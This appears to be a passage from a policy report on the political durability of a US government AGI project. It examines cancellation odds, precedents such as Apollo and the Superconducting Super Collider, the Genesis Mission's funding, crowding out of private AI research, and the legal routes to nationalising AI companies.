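A project with a 5 per cent risk of cancellation each year has about an 86 per cent chance of lasting three years, but only about a 40 per cent chance of lasting eighteen. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2045, the yearly risk would have to be about 1.2 per cent or lower.

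The formula adds to the case for a late sprint. At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, a sprint that began in 2039 would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting the six years to 2045, compared with 40 per cent if it began in 2027. The standby organisation would have to survive the twelve years before the sprint, but it would be a smaller target for budget cutters, and if it were cut, a later Congress could rebuild it cheaply.

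Real risks vary over time, partly because of elections. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Congress often ended or restructured these programmes. It was most likely to end, cut or transform a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. Control of the House has changed four times in the eighteen years to 2026, counting the Democrats' victory in November, so an AGI project would probably face several such Congresses.

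A project backed by only one party would be most likely to lose its funding in the years after a change of party control. If the risk is 2 per cent in each of fifteen ordinary years and 15 per cent in each of three years after such a change, the chance of reaching 2045 is 0.98¹⁵ × 0.85³, or about 45 per cent. It would be about 70 per cent if the risk were 2 per cent in all eighteen years. Founders who want the project to last would therefore benefit from winning votes from both parties at the start, even if this means a smaller budget.

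An agency's risk of closure also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians judge an agency largely by its occasional visible failures. A new agency has had little time to fail, so politicians have little evidence against it. The risk of closure rises as evidence comes in, then falls for agencies that survive. Carpenter and Lewis found this pattern in the records of American agencies created after the Second World War. If today's methods lacked a crucial idea, an AGI project would be vulnerable when this risk peaks, because it would have spent a great deal and might have no breakthrough to show for it.

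Selection may also explain some of the fall in risk with age. Suppose half of all projects had a yearly risk of 1 per cent and the other half 9 per cent, and nobody could tell them apart at the start. The average risk would start at 5 per cent, but 51 per cent of the projects would survive eighteen years, compared with the 40 per cent in the table. After ten years, 70 per cent of the survivors would be of the safer kind. Congress and potential recruits could therefore learn a lot about a project's chances of reaching 2045 from its first decade.

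### Four large projects

Most federal programmes are far smaller than an AGI project would be, and few are meant to build a single thing. The four projects below are closer matches in that respect, but four cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

| Project | Period | Money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 1941–1945 | About $2 billion, hidden in other budgets | A working bomb before any public debate about the cost |
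| Apollo | 1961–1972 | NASA's spending rose from $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, then fell | Six Moon landings; NASA dropped three more |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987–1993 | About $2 billion spent; estimated total rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion | Congress cancelled it during construction |
| Space station | Announced 1984; first part in orbit 1998 | Held to about $2.1 billion a year from 1993 | Survived a House vote by a margin of one |

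The Manhattan Project barely had to deal with Congress. President Roosevelt paid for early work from funds he controlled, and the Army put later money under vague headings in its wartime budget. A few leaders of the House and Senate learned what the money was for in 1944 and helped pass it without debate. An AGI project could not hide its funding this way for long. At $100 billion a year, it would cost nearly as much as all American intelligence work, which received about $106 billion from Congress in 2024.

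Funding for nuclear weapons became secure once the weapons existed. Congress moved the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission after the war, abolished that agency in the 1970s and soon afterwards created the Department of Energy, but it kept funding the weapons throughout. The department's 2027 budget request totals $53.9 billion, of which $32.8 billion is for the agency that maintains them, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). An AGI project would have nothing comparable to offer before 2045 unless its earlier systems became indispensable to the armed forces or the economy.

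Supporters of an AGI project often cite Apollo, which outlasted the president who began it. But NASA's spending peaked after five years, and by 1969, the year of the first landing, it had fallen by more than a quarter. Apollo could finish on a shrinking budget because NASA had already paid for most of the rockets, spacecraft and launch sites. Competition with the Soviet Union also gave Congress a reason to keep going, and President Kennedy's public deadline of the end of the decade made it hard to cancel the program shortly before a landing. If an AGI project followed the same path from 2027, its spending would peak in 2032, with thirteen years to go. Its chips would wear out or become obsolete long before the end, so it could not rely on equipment bought before the cuts.

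The other two projects are unusually easy to compare because the House voted on them on consecutive days in June 1993. The Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in a 54-mile ring under Texas, and the space station was still a design with nothing in orbit. President Reagan had backed both, both had run far over their first estimates, and the House had more than a hundred new members who had promised to cut the deficit. On 23 June a proposal to end the station failed by 215 votes to 216. The next day the House voted by 280 to 150 to end the Super Collider. The Senate tried to save it, but the House refused again in October, by about two to one, and the project ended with about 14 miles of tunnel dug.

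Several differences probably helped the station. Its contractors worked in many states, whereas most of the about 25 states that had competed for the Super Collider lost much of their interest when the government chose Texas in 1988. Canada, Japan and European countries had signed agreements to build parts of the station, but foreign governments never gave the Super Collider the large sums its managers had counted on. President Clinton had also ordered a cheaper design for the station, and later in 1993 the administration brought in Russia, which gave the project a new foreign policy purpose. In 1994 the House voted to keep the station by a margin of more than 100 votes.

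These patterns suggest that an AGI project would face a trade-off between political support and security, though they aren't rules, since one changed vote in June 1993 would have reversed the House's decision on the station. Spreading work across many states and allied countries would win votes, as it has for NASA's Space Launch System rocket, but it would also give spies more places to look and might split up teams that should work together. The desert compound that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would be easier to guard but would give most members of Congress no local reason to defend its funding.

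### Projects that shrink or change purpose

Under the survival formula, a project survives as long as Congress gives it some money. That standard is too low, because a project can lose its ability to reach AGI even if Congress never votes to end it.

A project's budget can shrink without anyone proposing a cut. If Congress held a project at $100 billion a year and prices rose by 2.5 per cent a year, the budget for 2045 would buy only what $64 billion bought in 2027. Rival spending by private companies could make the project fall behind even faster. A capped budget also delayed the space station, which Reagan asked NASA in 1984 to build within a decade. Its first long-term crew did not arrive until 2000.

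A project's goals can change too. Some changes are healthy. Researchers should be free to drop a technical approach that does not work, and the Fifth Generation project would have benefited from such a change. It is different if a project founded to build AGI keeps its name and staff but turns to whatever the current administration wants, such as drone software or digitising tax records. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme moved partly in this direction when it turned from machine intelligence to fast computers. Berry, Burden and Howell were right to treat restructuring separately from termination, because a count of surviving programmes would miss it.

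Suppose that each year brings a 5 per cent risk of cancellation, a 3 per cent risk of a crippling cut and a 2 per cent risk of a change of purpose, all independent. The chance of avoiding all three is about 74 per cent over three years and 16 per cent over eighteen. The inputs are guesses, and a later Congress could reverse a bad cut, so the true figure might be much higher. Even so, the chance that the project can still do its job in 2045 must be lower than the 40 per cent in the first table, which is the chance that it still exists, at least in name.

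A severely underfunded project may in one respect be worse than a cancelled one, because it may keep researchers and chips from other work for years while officials assure the public that the country has an AGI programme.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme and not an AGI project, is a current test of many of these problems. Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026) explains that President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and that its main product will be a computing platform that lets scientists train models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "national AI-for-science ecosystem". By October 2026 the department was calling the work "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which makes it sound closer to an AGI project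 than it is. The phrase appears in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which counted 297 projects in the first year.

The programme's politics are still relevant because it depends on annual appropriations. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Its official aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which ends in late 2035, after two more presidential elections. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, has told the national laboratories to aim for the same gains in half the time. The earlier target may impress Congress, but it also lets critics declare failure sooner.

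The order came with no defined budget. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a think tank analysis, traces the first funding. The department gave out $320 million to develop the platform and offered another $294 million to research teams. Most of this came from its regular appropriations or from money that laboratories may spend on research they choose. A 2025 tax and spending law supplied some of the rest, with $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Another $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers followed in October 2026, according to Graham (2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

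The figures in official announcements are much larger. In July 2026 Kratsios announced commitments of more than $5 billion from over fifteen agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that companies have pledged a further $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. These pledges are useful, but they are not appropriations for Genesis. Each agency's commitment depends on its next budget, and companies can lose interest.

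Congress has been much less generous. For 2027 the president asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The money would support three AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, along with work on quantum computing (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The House Appropriations Committee gave the office nothing. It still advertised its bill as furthering the Genesis order, but it wanted more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists.

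The House committee recommended 3 per cent more for the department than in 2026, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, but it put that money into established programmes. The Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, would get $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the president had requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. It caps funding for Genesis-related work across three offices at about $467.8 million, so the Senate also rejected the $1.2 billion office, FedScoop reports. The cap is about 39 per cent of the request, although the two sums do not cover exactly the same things. If the draft became law, Genesis would survive its first full budget cycle as a smaller programme in older offices. Gil responds that Genesis is a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot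 reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. The department's chief of staff has also said that it will need a lot more money.

Scientists have argued over whether Genesis takes money from other research. The president's 2027 budget would cut the Office of Science by 13 per cent and its biological and environmental research by 54 per cent. Some of the remaining environmental modelling would focus on AI and Genesis. Cho, a science journalist, quotes observers who feared even before this request that the Office of Science would shrink into a home for "misfit research". Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* quotes a policy researcher who welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about the 55 per cent cut proposed for the NSF at the same time.

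In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. IFP found that the programme's 26 original goals largely came from existing projects at the national laboratories. Giving an existing fusion project a Genesis label takes nothing from other work, but a laboratory that starts a new AI project from a fixed budget has to stop something else. Zhang reports that the proposed $1.2 billion would come from unspent money for hydrogen projects, while the House Science Committee describes it as a transfer from the Office of Science.

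The dispute could do political damage whoever is right. Some physicists in other fields publicly opposed the Super Collider because they feared for their own budgets, which gave Congress respectable scientific reasons to end it. A national AGI project would be far more exposed to this kind of opposition, because the entire Office of Science budget would cover only about a month of a $100 billion sprint.

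Genesis also faces a version of the choice between the space station and the Super Collider. Its 26 goals range from particle physics to construction and nuclear clean-up, so nearly every laboratory has a stake in it. IFP thinks this is too many, notes that the Manhattan Project had one, and advises the department to pick a few whose results it can measure. IFP admits that laboratories and their members of Congress might resist if their subjects were not chosen. Choosing fewer goals would probably help Genesis produce results, but it could lose votes in Congress before it had results to show.

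On 7 December 2026 the programme still had no budget for the year. Congress had passed a stopgap in September (CBS News, *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms*, 2026), but it was due to expire on 11 December, and lawmakers had not agreed what would follow. Some wanted to combine government funding with the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026) reports that a group of hardline House Republicans opposed this and could block the necessary vote. Trapnell writes that a senator on the appropriations committee expected another continuing resolution into February or March. A simple extension would keep the Department of Energy at 2026 spending levels for five or six months of the fiscal year, regardless of either chamber's view of Genesis.

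Congress refused Genesis $1.2 billion, but members who see little urgency in faster materials research might still fund an AGI project costing more than eighty times as much to stop China from gaining decisive capabilities. However, Genesis failed to get the money despite a presidential order, willing companies and friendly words from the House committee. Even with the same advantages, an AGI project would need a reason for urgency that lasted until 2045, and fear of an imminent Chinese breakthrough would be hard to maintain for eighteen years if none came.

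A new House will take office in January 2027, and according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), the Democrat Zoe Lofgren is likely to lead its science committee. A Democratic chair would not necessarily be bad for Genesis. At a hearing in December 2025, Deborah Ross, another Democrat on the committee, was enthusiastic about the programme but warned that the administration's cuts to the Department of Energy would harm it, according to AIP. The Biden administration had proposed a similar AI-for-science programme called FASST, which never got past the planning stage. If the next president drops the Genesis name, the national laboratories may well continue much of the same work under another name.

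## Would public money displace private AI research or be outspent by it?

A sprint at $100 billion a year would be far larger than the Genesis Mission, but private companies would still outspend it several times over. The easiest figure to compare is their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the companies' forecasts for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the four companies' spending at nearly three times its level two years ago.

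The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress. (Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 per cent for the Apollo years covers all of NASA's work.) The same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year. Fortune (2026) reported an investment firm's estimate that $646 billion of spending by the big technology companies would equal about 2 per cent of GDP. On that basis, $740 billion is about 2.3 per cent, nearly six times the peak share of either project.

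The gap in AI research spending is smaller than the gap between these totals. The $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services at all four companies, and some spending abroad. Companies also use many of their AI chips to serve customers, whereas a government project could use all of its chips for research. But even if only half of the $740 billion were for AI, that half would be about three times a Manhattan-sized budget.

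Epoch AI's estimate of how large an AI Manhattan Project could be became outdated quickly for the same reason. In July 2025, Epoch AI imagined the government merging private computing resources and spending up to $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the project would have had the equivalent of 27 million H100s, then a leading Nvidia chip, and needed 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI noted that this spending was close to what American companies were already on course to pay Nvidia. It also calculated that merging the computing resources, which companies were going to own anyway, would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year, half of the two-year gain it expected from the whole project.

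Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Epoch AI assumes that they lose their value over four years and that hardware makes up about 80 per cent of a project's costs. At $100 billion a year, a project would buy $1.44 trillion of hardware over eighteen years. In 2045, only the last four years' purchases, worth $320 billion when new, would still have any value. Companies replace chips too, but they can pay for new ones out of sales, while a project would have to ask Congress for the money.

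A project that waited would also get more computing for its money. Epoch AI assumes each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year. If that continued, a dollar spent in 2039 would buy about 23 times as much as a dollar spent in 2027. This is another reason to prefer a late sprint, unless early computing leads to discoveries that the project could not make later.

### Three kinds of project

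How much private research a government project displaced would depend on its legal powers as well as its budget. A project that was only an extra funder would pay for research through grants, contracts or its own laboratories, and would compete for staff and chips like anyone else. A project with priority customer status could also make suppliers fill its orders first. A project with a legal monopoly would be the only organisation allowed to do certain work, such as training AI models above a set size.

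| Effect on | Extra funder | Priority customer | Legal monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' pay | Rises as employers compete for staff | Rises in the same way | Could fall, because frontier researchers have one possible employer |
| Computing power | Project pays the market price | Project gets chips first and companies wait | Companies keep chips only for permitted work |
| Published ideas | Government can require publication | Depends on the contract | Project decides what to release |
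| Competition | Grants can help new laboratories | Companies with government contracts gain an advantage | None at the frontier inside the United States |

### Adding a new funder

Public research crowds out private research when it takes staff, equipment or customers that private laboratories would otherwise have. Suppose 10,000 people can do frontier AI research, each costs $1 million a year, and private laboratories employ them all. The government then spends $2 billion a year hiring researchers. If nobody new can join the field and the laboratories keep spending $10 billion, pay rises by 20 per cent. The laboratories can then afford only 8,333 researchers and the government employs the other 1,667, so the extra $2 billion raises pay without producing more research.

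In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that a good deal of federal research money had gone into higher pay for scientists, because most research spending pays salaries and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Using wage data from a national survey, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignored this effect might have overstated the benefits of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent. The higher pay also hurt companies that received no federal money. The column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that had to pay their electrical engineers more because the government was also hiring electrical engineers.

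A long wait should weaken this effect. Someone who enters university in 2027 could have a doctorate by 2037, so higher pay would have time to attract more people to the field. Chips also account for a far larger share of the cost of AI research than of the research Goolsbee studied. As AI systems take over research tasks, computing power may replace people as the scarce resource. A new funder would probably raise pay most in its first few years, and most of all for the few hundred people who have led large training runs.

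In the example above, private laboratories lost a sixth of their researchers while their spending stayed the same. A study that measured only spending would have found no crowding out. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, make a similar point about tax credits for research. They reviewed about thirty studies, more of which suggested that public research encourages private research than that it replaces it. But they called the overall findings "ambivalent" and declined to average them, because the studies covered very different programmes and none was a proper experiment. Governments choose which companies to fund, and a company that wins a contract might have increased its research anyway.

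Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoided much of this problem by studying defence spending. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, which have little to do with how promising an industry's research is. Some industries, such as aerospace, always get a large share of the money. They used each industry's usual share to predict how much extra research funding it would get when a country's defence research budget grew, then looked at what companies did the following year. Their data covered 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years.

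When public funding of an industry's research rose by 10 per cent, its companies spent about 5 per cent more of their own money on research. In a separate sample of more than 12,000 French firms, private spending rose by about 1.2 per cent, or €0.85 for each extra public euro. The number of research staff also tended to rise by more than their pay, which suggests that industries could find more researchers than Goolsbee's account implies, perhaps by hiring from other industries or countries. The employment result is less certain because most of the estimates using the defence budget method were too imprecise to confirm it.

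Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons why public money might attract private money. It can pay for laboratories that companies also use for their own projects, it can produce knowledge that other companies build on, and it can help companies that have trouble borrowing. The largest AI companies already have laboratories, and until recently they had plenty of cash, so the first and third reasons apply better to start-ups. An AGI project that published its findings could still give every company something to build on, but it would help foreign companies too. In the OECD data, public research in one country tended to raise private research in the same industry elsewhere, which would work against a project meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

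*Moonshot*, a study of the space race by Kantor and Whalley (2023), gives a less encouraging picture. Private contractors employed 90 per cent of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed. They then used patents from before 1958 to identify the American counties and industries that already specialised in these technologies, and compared their later growth with that of other counties and industries. Because the list was based on Soviet technology, it did not depend on where NASA had chosen to spend its money.

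Employment and investment at contractors grew strongly, often by 35 to 50 per cent, but Florida State University (2026) reports that other local industries and neighbouring areas gained little. Each dollar of space spending raised local output by about $0.30, against $0.60 to $0.80 for ordinary government spending. An earlier version of the study put the figure at $1.60, about the same as other government spending, so the exact number is uncertain. Neither version found wider gains in productivity. Kantor and Whalley also found that inventors in space-related fields moved to the places where NASA's contractors worked, which fits Goolsbee's concern about where a large project gets its staff. Their study covers only manufacturing and leaves out universities and NASA's own research centres, where more of the basic science was done.

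The results for broader research are much better. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies and estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent on non-defence research. This supports funding a range of basic AI research during a long wait for transformative AI more than it supports a crash programme, which would resemble Apollo more than those agencies' ordinary work.

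The Human Genome Project is a rare case of a public project racing a private company to the same result. It began in 1990 and was due to finish reading the human genome by 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that promised to do it in three years with a faster method and at much lower cost. The public laboratories brought their deadlines forward, announced a draft jointly with Celera in June 2000, and finished in 2003, two years ahead of the original date.

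The public laboratories released new data within 24 hours. Celera used this data to assemble its own version of the genome, which lowered its production costs. But Celera planned to make money by selling access to its database, and customers had less reason to pay as the free version improved. Celera later stopped selling subscriptions and made its data public. A government that gave away a leading AI model could similarly reduce demand for companies' paid models, even if it hired none of their researchers. The comparison is limited because everyone knew what a finished genome would look like and nobody expected the winner to gain a military advantage.

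An extra funder spending $100 billion a year would probably be too small to displace most private AI research. It would do the most good in areas that companies neglect, because it would compete with them least there for staff and customers.

### Going to the front of the queue

If chips are scarce, a government with priority could displace private research that it could not outbid. The U.S.-China Commission's plan would give the government that priority through a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings that the Defense Production Act lets it attach to an order. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, suppliers must put orders with the lower rating, DO, ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders ahead of both. Most Pentagon contracts already carry a DO rating, according to a guide from NDIA, a defence industry association, but very few programmes get a DX.

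The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), sets out the rules for priority orders. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first determine in writing that a programme needs priority for national defence, and the buyer must have written authorization to use the priority rating. A supplier then has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order, and must explain any rejection. Once it accepts, it can put the same rating on its own orders for parts, which extends the priority down the supply chain. The law does not cover employment contracts, so a project could get chips ahead of other buyers but would still have to persuade researchers to join.

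Suppose suppliers can deliver $400 billion of AI chips to American buyers in a given year, and a government project places a rated order for $80 billion. Other buyers would then get $320 billion, a fifth less than they would have had, because a rating changes who gets the chips but not how many are available that year.

The government could increase the supply of chips over several years. A manufacturer would have reason to build another factory if it trusted the government to buy $80 billion of chips every year, but would be less likely to build one if the order depended on an annual vote in Congress. A steady order during a long wait could therefore displace much less private research than a sudden one in the early 2040s. A standby organisation could reduce this disadvantage of sprinting late by ordering chips several years before it needed them.

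The rating also has no legal force abroad. It binds every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Although a DX order could make Nvidia serve the project first, it could not make a Taiwanese factory produce more chips or put Nvidia's order ahead of another customer's. If companies expected the project to be served ahead of them for eighteen years, they could also build more data centres in countries where the rating does not apply.

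A government project could also take electricity from companies that had planned to use it. Epoch AI suggested that its hypothetical project could get its 7.4 gigawatts from 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but much of that power was already meant for data centres.

Priority would also give an advantage to large laboratories with government contracts, which could use the rating to buy chips for those contracts while smaller laboratories without them would have to wait. Over time, only a few companies might still be able to bid for the work. The government could limit this by giving several laboratories rated contracts, or by reserving some of the project's computing power for outside researchers.

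A project with a DX rating would also be hard to hide. According to Department of Defense (2002) guidance, the department's list of DX-rated programmes is unclassified, so foreign governments could learn that an AI project had first claim on American chips.

### A legal monopoly

A government monopoly would displace private research by law, whatever its budget. Congress created one in 1946, when it gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Eight years later, it allowed private companies to own and run nuclear power stations. An AI monopoly would probably face pressure to admit private companies sooner, because companies already sell AI to many millions of people. Congress could let them keep selling existing models and reserve only the training of more powerful ones for the government.

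The studies of public research offer little evidence about such a project. Moretti and colleagues measured what happened when governments changed their spending and companies remained free to respond. Under a monopoly, all three reasons for expecting public money to attract private money would become much weaker or disappear. Companies could not build on public research at the frontier, even if the government shared it, or use a publicly funded laboratory for their own frontier projects. Help with borrowing would be no use to a company barred from the work. Secrecy might also cut off the flow of ideas to research that was still legal.

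The studies also mostly leave out government laboratories. David and colleagues concentrated on public contracts and grants to companies. Moretti and colleagues counted only publicly funded research carried out by companies, and when they added government money for universities and public laboratories, they found no significant effect on private research. The size of an AGI project also makes the findings harder to apply. The United States spent about $78 billion on defence research in 2016, so after adjusting for inflation, a project costing $100 billion a year would be about as large as the entire defence research budget whose changes Moretti and colleagues used to estimate the effect.

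A government monopoly is better judged by whether it would do more useful research than the companies it replaced. Suppose companies would have spent $150 billion a year on frontier research, and the government replaced this with $100 billion. The government project would have to be 1.5 times as productive per dollar to match them. It might achieve that for a while, because it could avoid duplicated experiments and combine everyone's chips. Epoch AI estimates that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have.

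But pooling provides this gain only once. Suppose a monopoly starts with 4.5 times the computing power of the leading private company and expands it by 30 per cent a year, whereas under competition that company would have expanded its own by 50 per cent a year. The monopoly's advantage would disappear after about 10.5 years (4.5 × 1.3ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years). A monopoly created in 2027 would still be ahead in 2030 but behind by 2038. These growth rates are invented, and the monopoly would keep its lead if it grew as fast as the companies would have. Still, a merger that makes sense for a three-year race could leave a country with less computing power in 2045 than it would have had without the merger.

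An AI monopoly would also remove competition as a check on the project's choices. Celera's challenge gave the Human Genome Project a reason to move faster. If the managers of an AI monopoly chose the wrong method, no American company could legally build a better system to prove it. Foreign companies could, and American researchers who disagreed with the project might go to work for them. Someone who wants to slow AI down may consider the loss of competing research a benefit, although rivals abroad would have to slow down too.

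### If private investors withdraw

The comparison with private spending assumes that investors will keep funding AI research, but they may not do so for eighteen years. That risk is the best argument for public money during a long wait. Private investors usually want returns within a few years, while a government can fund research that may not succeed until the 2040s. If AI investment had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of at least one collapse by 2045 would be about 85 per cent.

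On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about AI spending, and AI shares fell further in November. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Companies are borrowing more as a result. Nvidia has also been pulling back from circular financing, in which it invests in companies that then buy its chips. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* argues that tighter financing could eventually force companies to postpone or reduce their plans.

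None of this amounts to a collapse in research. The companies were still planning enormous budgets when their shares fell, and Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest financial year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth to 2030 as feasible but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Laboratories that depend on outside investors would be more exposed to such a change than Microsoft.

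Crowding out would be a much smaller concern after a collapse. The government could hire researchers who had already been laid off and rent idle data centres cheaply, so a dollar of public money would add more research than it would in a boom. But if the four big companies cut their capital spending by three-quarters, they would spend $555 billion less a year, and a $100 billion project would replace less than a fifth of that. The government could still keep the most experienced teams together. Even the $5 billion standby organisation could pay 2,000 researchers $500,000 each and have $4 billion left for computing, which the Genesis Mission could not do at its present size.

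But politicians may lose interest at the same time as investors. Stine describes this happening in energy research. Congress greatly increased funding after the oil crisis of 1973, and in 1980 it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that companies considered too risky. Oil prices then fell, and the corporation closed in 1986. Cheap oil had made alternative fuels less attractive to companies and helped remove the political reason to fund them. After a crash in AI shares, Congress could similarly decide that AGI had been a fantasy, just when public money would be most useful.

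The government's best response would also depend on what caused the crash. If investors left because interest rates had risen or companies had borrowed too much, the research might be as promising as before, and the government would have good reason to keep it going. If they left because today's methods had stopped improving, saving the same laboratories would preserve the wrong work, and the government should instead hire some of their people to try different approaches. It might take officials several years to learn which explanation was right, so they should fund some of the existing research and some alternatives.

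Companies might also take greater risks if they expected the government to rescue them. Public research contracts would reduce this danger, because the government could pay for work and computing time without protecting shareholders from their losses. Buying failing companies outright would raise further questions about ownership.

If private AI investment collapsed, a government rescue would have to be quick. Researchers who lose their jobs may move to other fields within months, and chips that lose their value over four years lose about a quarter of it in the first. Congress often takes months just to pass a regular budget. It could prepare by giving a standby organisation a reserve fund and permission to spend it if private AI investment fell below a set level. But members would have to vote on the money while investors were still confident, when it would be hardest to persuade Congress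 that the fund would be needed.

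## Would public ownership of AI companies survive changes of government?

A government that doubted private investors' patience could take over AI companies instead of only funding research. In the baseline case, public ownership would then have to survive five presidential elections. Its opponents would probably win at least one, and could then sell the companies, return them to their former owners, or keep them and run them for a different purpose.

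### What a takeover would require

A president acting alone almost certainly could not nationalize an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to take private property and he had it from neither. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize industries in labour disputes. In an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when used against Congress's wishes.

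Declaring a national emergency would not remove this obstacle, because a declaration only lets the president use powers Congress has already written into law. A provision of the 1948 draft law comes fairly close to what a president would need. It allows the government to take possession of a plant, for a fair rent, if the owner refuses a priority order for military goods. But Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a court might not accept that an AI model is the kind of article it covers.

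Officials usually mention the Defense Production Act. It lets a president make companies accept contracts and put government orders first, and it lets him or her allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let it reach. The 1950 Act also included a power to seize property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

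Even the surviving powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are temporary. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them only to September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years, but the powers would still expire fourteen years before 2045.

The government has recently bought shares in companies without clear permission from Congress. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) examines these purchases, including 15 per cent of MP Materials, a rare-earths company, for $400 million. The White House asked Congress for explicit power to buy such stakes and did not get it, but the Pentagon bought them anyway. Press concludes that the purchases are probably unlawful and that the government might have to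 unwind them. The companies that received money have little reason to sue, but a rival bidding for the same contracts might. The Senate has since passed a defence bill that would give the power to a single Pentagon office and limit its use.

An act of Congress would settle the question of authority, but the government would still owe the owners "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment, which courts usually take to mean the market price. Financial News (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June, enough to pay for eight and a half years of the $100 billion-a-year sprint. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) values half of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, nearly a quarter of annual American output. If Congress borrowed that sum at 4 per cent, the interest would be $280 billion a year. AI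 shares have fallen since both estimates, but even at half the price, full compensation would cost far more than any research programme in American history.

### The ownership proposals of 2026

Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would avoid this cost by imposing a one-time tax of 50 per cent on large AI companies and collecting it in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work so that the public could own half of it.

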